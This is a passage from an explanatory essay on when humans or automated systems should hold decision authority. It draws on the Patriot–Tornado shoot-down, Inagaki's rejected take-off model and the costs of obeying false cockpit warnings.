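The Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew queried the track electronically, received no reply identifying the aircraft as friendly, and fired in self-defence. The UK Ministry of Defence's inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system.

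A bad input combined with a model error. The Tornado sent no reply, probably because its identification equipment had failed without the crew knowing. The computer misclassified the aircraft because its criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just the few that Iraq might have had, and were so broad that an aircraft descending towards its base could meet them.

The battery also lacked the means to check the computer's classification. Its own communications equipment had not yet arrived, so it had only indirect contact with its headquarters and no picture of the wider air traffic. It had not loaded the codes for a second identification mode either. According to the inquiry, if the crew had held their fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

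The crew could not have known this, and waiting would have been fatal if a missile had really been coming. But missiles were rare compared with friendly aircraft. The US Defense Science Board reported in 2005 that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign, while Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. Even a very low rate of misclassification could therefore produce more false threats than real ones.

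Petrov had more time than the Patriot crew and a strategic reason to doubt his warning. The crew's training had not prepared them to recognise false alarms, so it would be unfair to conclude that they simply needed his scepticism. The inquiry's findings point more to a need for tighter criteria and better communications than for braver operators.

### Who should decide on a rejected take-off

Sometimes neither a human nor a machine is the better decision-maker for an entire manoeuvre. Toshiyuki Inagaki, a researcher in human–machine systems, analysed such a case in *Situation-Adaptive Autonomy for Time-Critical Takeoff Decisions* (2000).

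Before each take-off, pilots calculate a decision speed called V1. If an engine fails below V1, the crew should normally stop. Above it, they should continue, because the aircraft can climb on the remaining engine but may no longer be able to stop on the runway. Deciding late to stop can therefore be worse than promptly deciding either to stop or to continue.

An airliner may gain about 4 knots a second near V1. If an engine warning appears 40 knots below V1, the pilots have around ten seconds to compare it with the engine instruments and the feel of the aircraft, but if it appears 8 knots below, they have only around two seconds.

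In Inagaki's model, the warning can be true or false, and the pilot can judge it correctly, judge it wrongly or hesitate. Inagaki compared the expected loss when the pilot has authority with the expected loss when the computer does, and concluded that authority should depend on the situation. The pilot should decide when there is time, but the computer should be able to decide and act when the warning comes so close to V1 that the pilot may hesitate.

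In an invented example, half of all engine warnings are false. A needless stop does 1 unit of harm, continuing when the pilot should have stopped does 4, and a stop begun too late does 20. A computer that stops at every warning causes an average of 0.5 units of harm per warning, all from false warnings. A pilot who has time and judges 95% of warnings correctly causes an average of 0.125, so the pilot should decide.

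Now let the pilot sometimes hesitate and stop too late. If the chance of this is k, the average loss is

(1 − k) × 0.125 + k × 20

This exceeds the computer's 0.5 once k is above about 1.9%. If nine warnings in ten are false, the computer makes many more needless stops, but the pilot still loses the advantage once k exceeds about 4%. The harm from hesitating can therefore outweigh a large advantage in judgement.

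The example treats a needless stop as fairly low-risk. That may not hold on a short or wet runway, where stopping close to V1 is itself risky. A computer acting on a faulty engine sensor would also stop automatically, so Inagaki's result depends on knowing how often the warning is false.

Airlines generally leave the decision to stop a take-off with the pilots, but simplify it. Crews stop for many kinds of fault at low speed, but above about 80 to 100 knots they stop only for a short list of serious ones, such as engine failure or fire. Many aircraft also suppress minor warnings during the fast part of the take-off, when checking them would do more harm than the faults themselves.

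### What makes a rule hold

As with the doctor's decision to order a test, a warning is worth obeying when p, the chance that it is true, exceeds C / (C + L). Here C is the loss from a needless response and L is the loss that obeying a true warning prevents.

If a crash is 100,000 times as bad as a needless go-around, pilots should go around even if only one warning in 100,000 is true. If a sudden climb in cruise is 100 times as costly as a go-around, they should obey only if at least about one in 1,000 is true. For the Patriot crew, C and L were both measured in lives. With equal losses on each side, the warning would have to be right more often than not. (These ratios are illustrations, not estimates.)

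If a needless response does little harm, a rule can therefore be worth following even when many of its inputs are bad, at least in theory. In practice, pilots who have heard dozens of false warnings may ignore the next one even if p is still well above the threshold, so false warnings need to be rare enough for crews to keep taking them seriously.

Designers should be able to make the rule easier to obey by reducing needless TCAS advisories. Olszta and Olson examined 36,689 advisories from five busy American areas, partly to find out whether some were nuisances triggered by normal, safe separation. Airbus has developed one function that reduces such advisories in crowded airspace and another that helps crews fly the remaining ones correctly. Neither function protects against interference.

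A rule also needs an exception for inputs known to be bad, triggered by evidence other than the warning itself. For a false terrain warning, that evidence might be a satellite clock that jumps or a position that doesn't match the inertial equipment's. Otherwise, any pilot surprised by a warning could invoke the exception, as the Superjet's captain in effect did.

At present, crews often have to notice such signs themselves. In September 2026, the US Government Accountability Office criticised the FAA for having no defined way to detect all threats to aviation's radio signals as they occur. According to Ryan, the FAA can investigate interference only after someone has reported it. Better monitoring could warn crews minutes before they enter a spoofed area, giving them time to compare their instruments.

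The crew could then decide in advance whether their procedures allow them to inhibit the forward-looking warning, and when they will restore it. They would make that judgement in a quieter part of the flight rather than in the seconds after a "pull up". They would also need a reminder to switch the warning back on, preferably one that does not depend on the satellite position.
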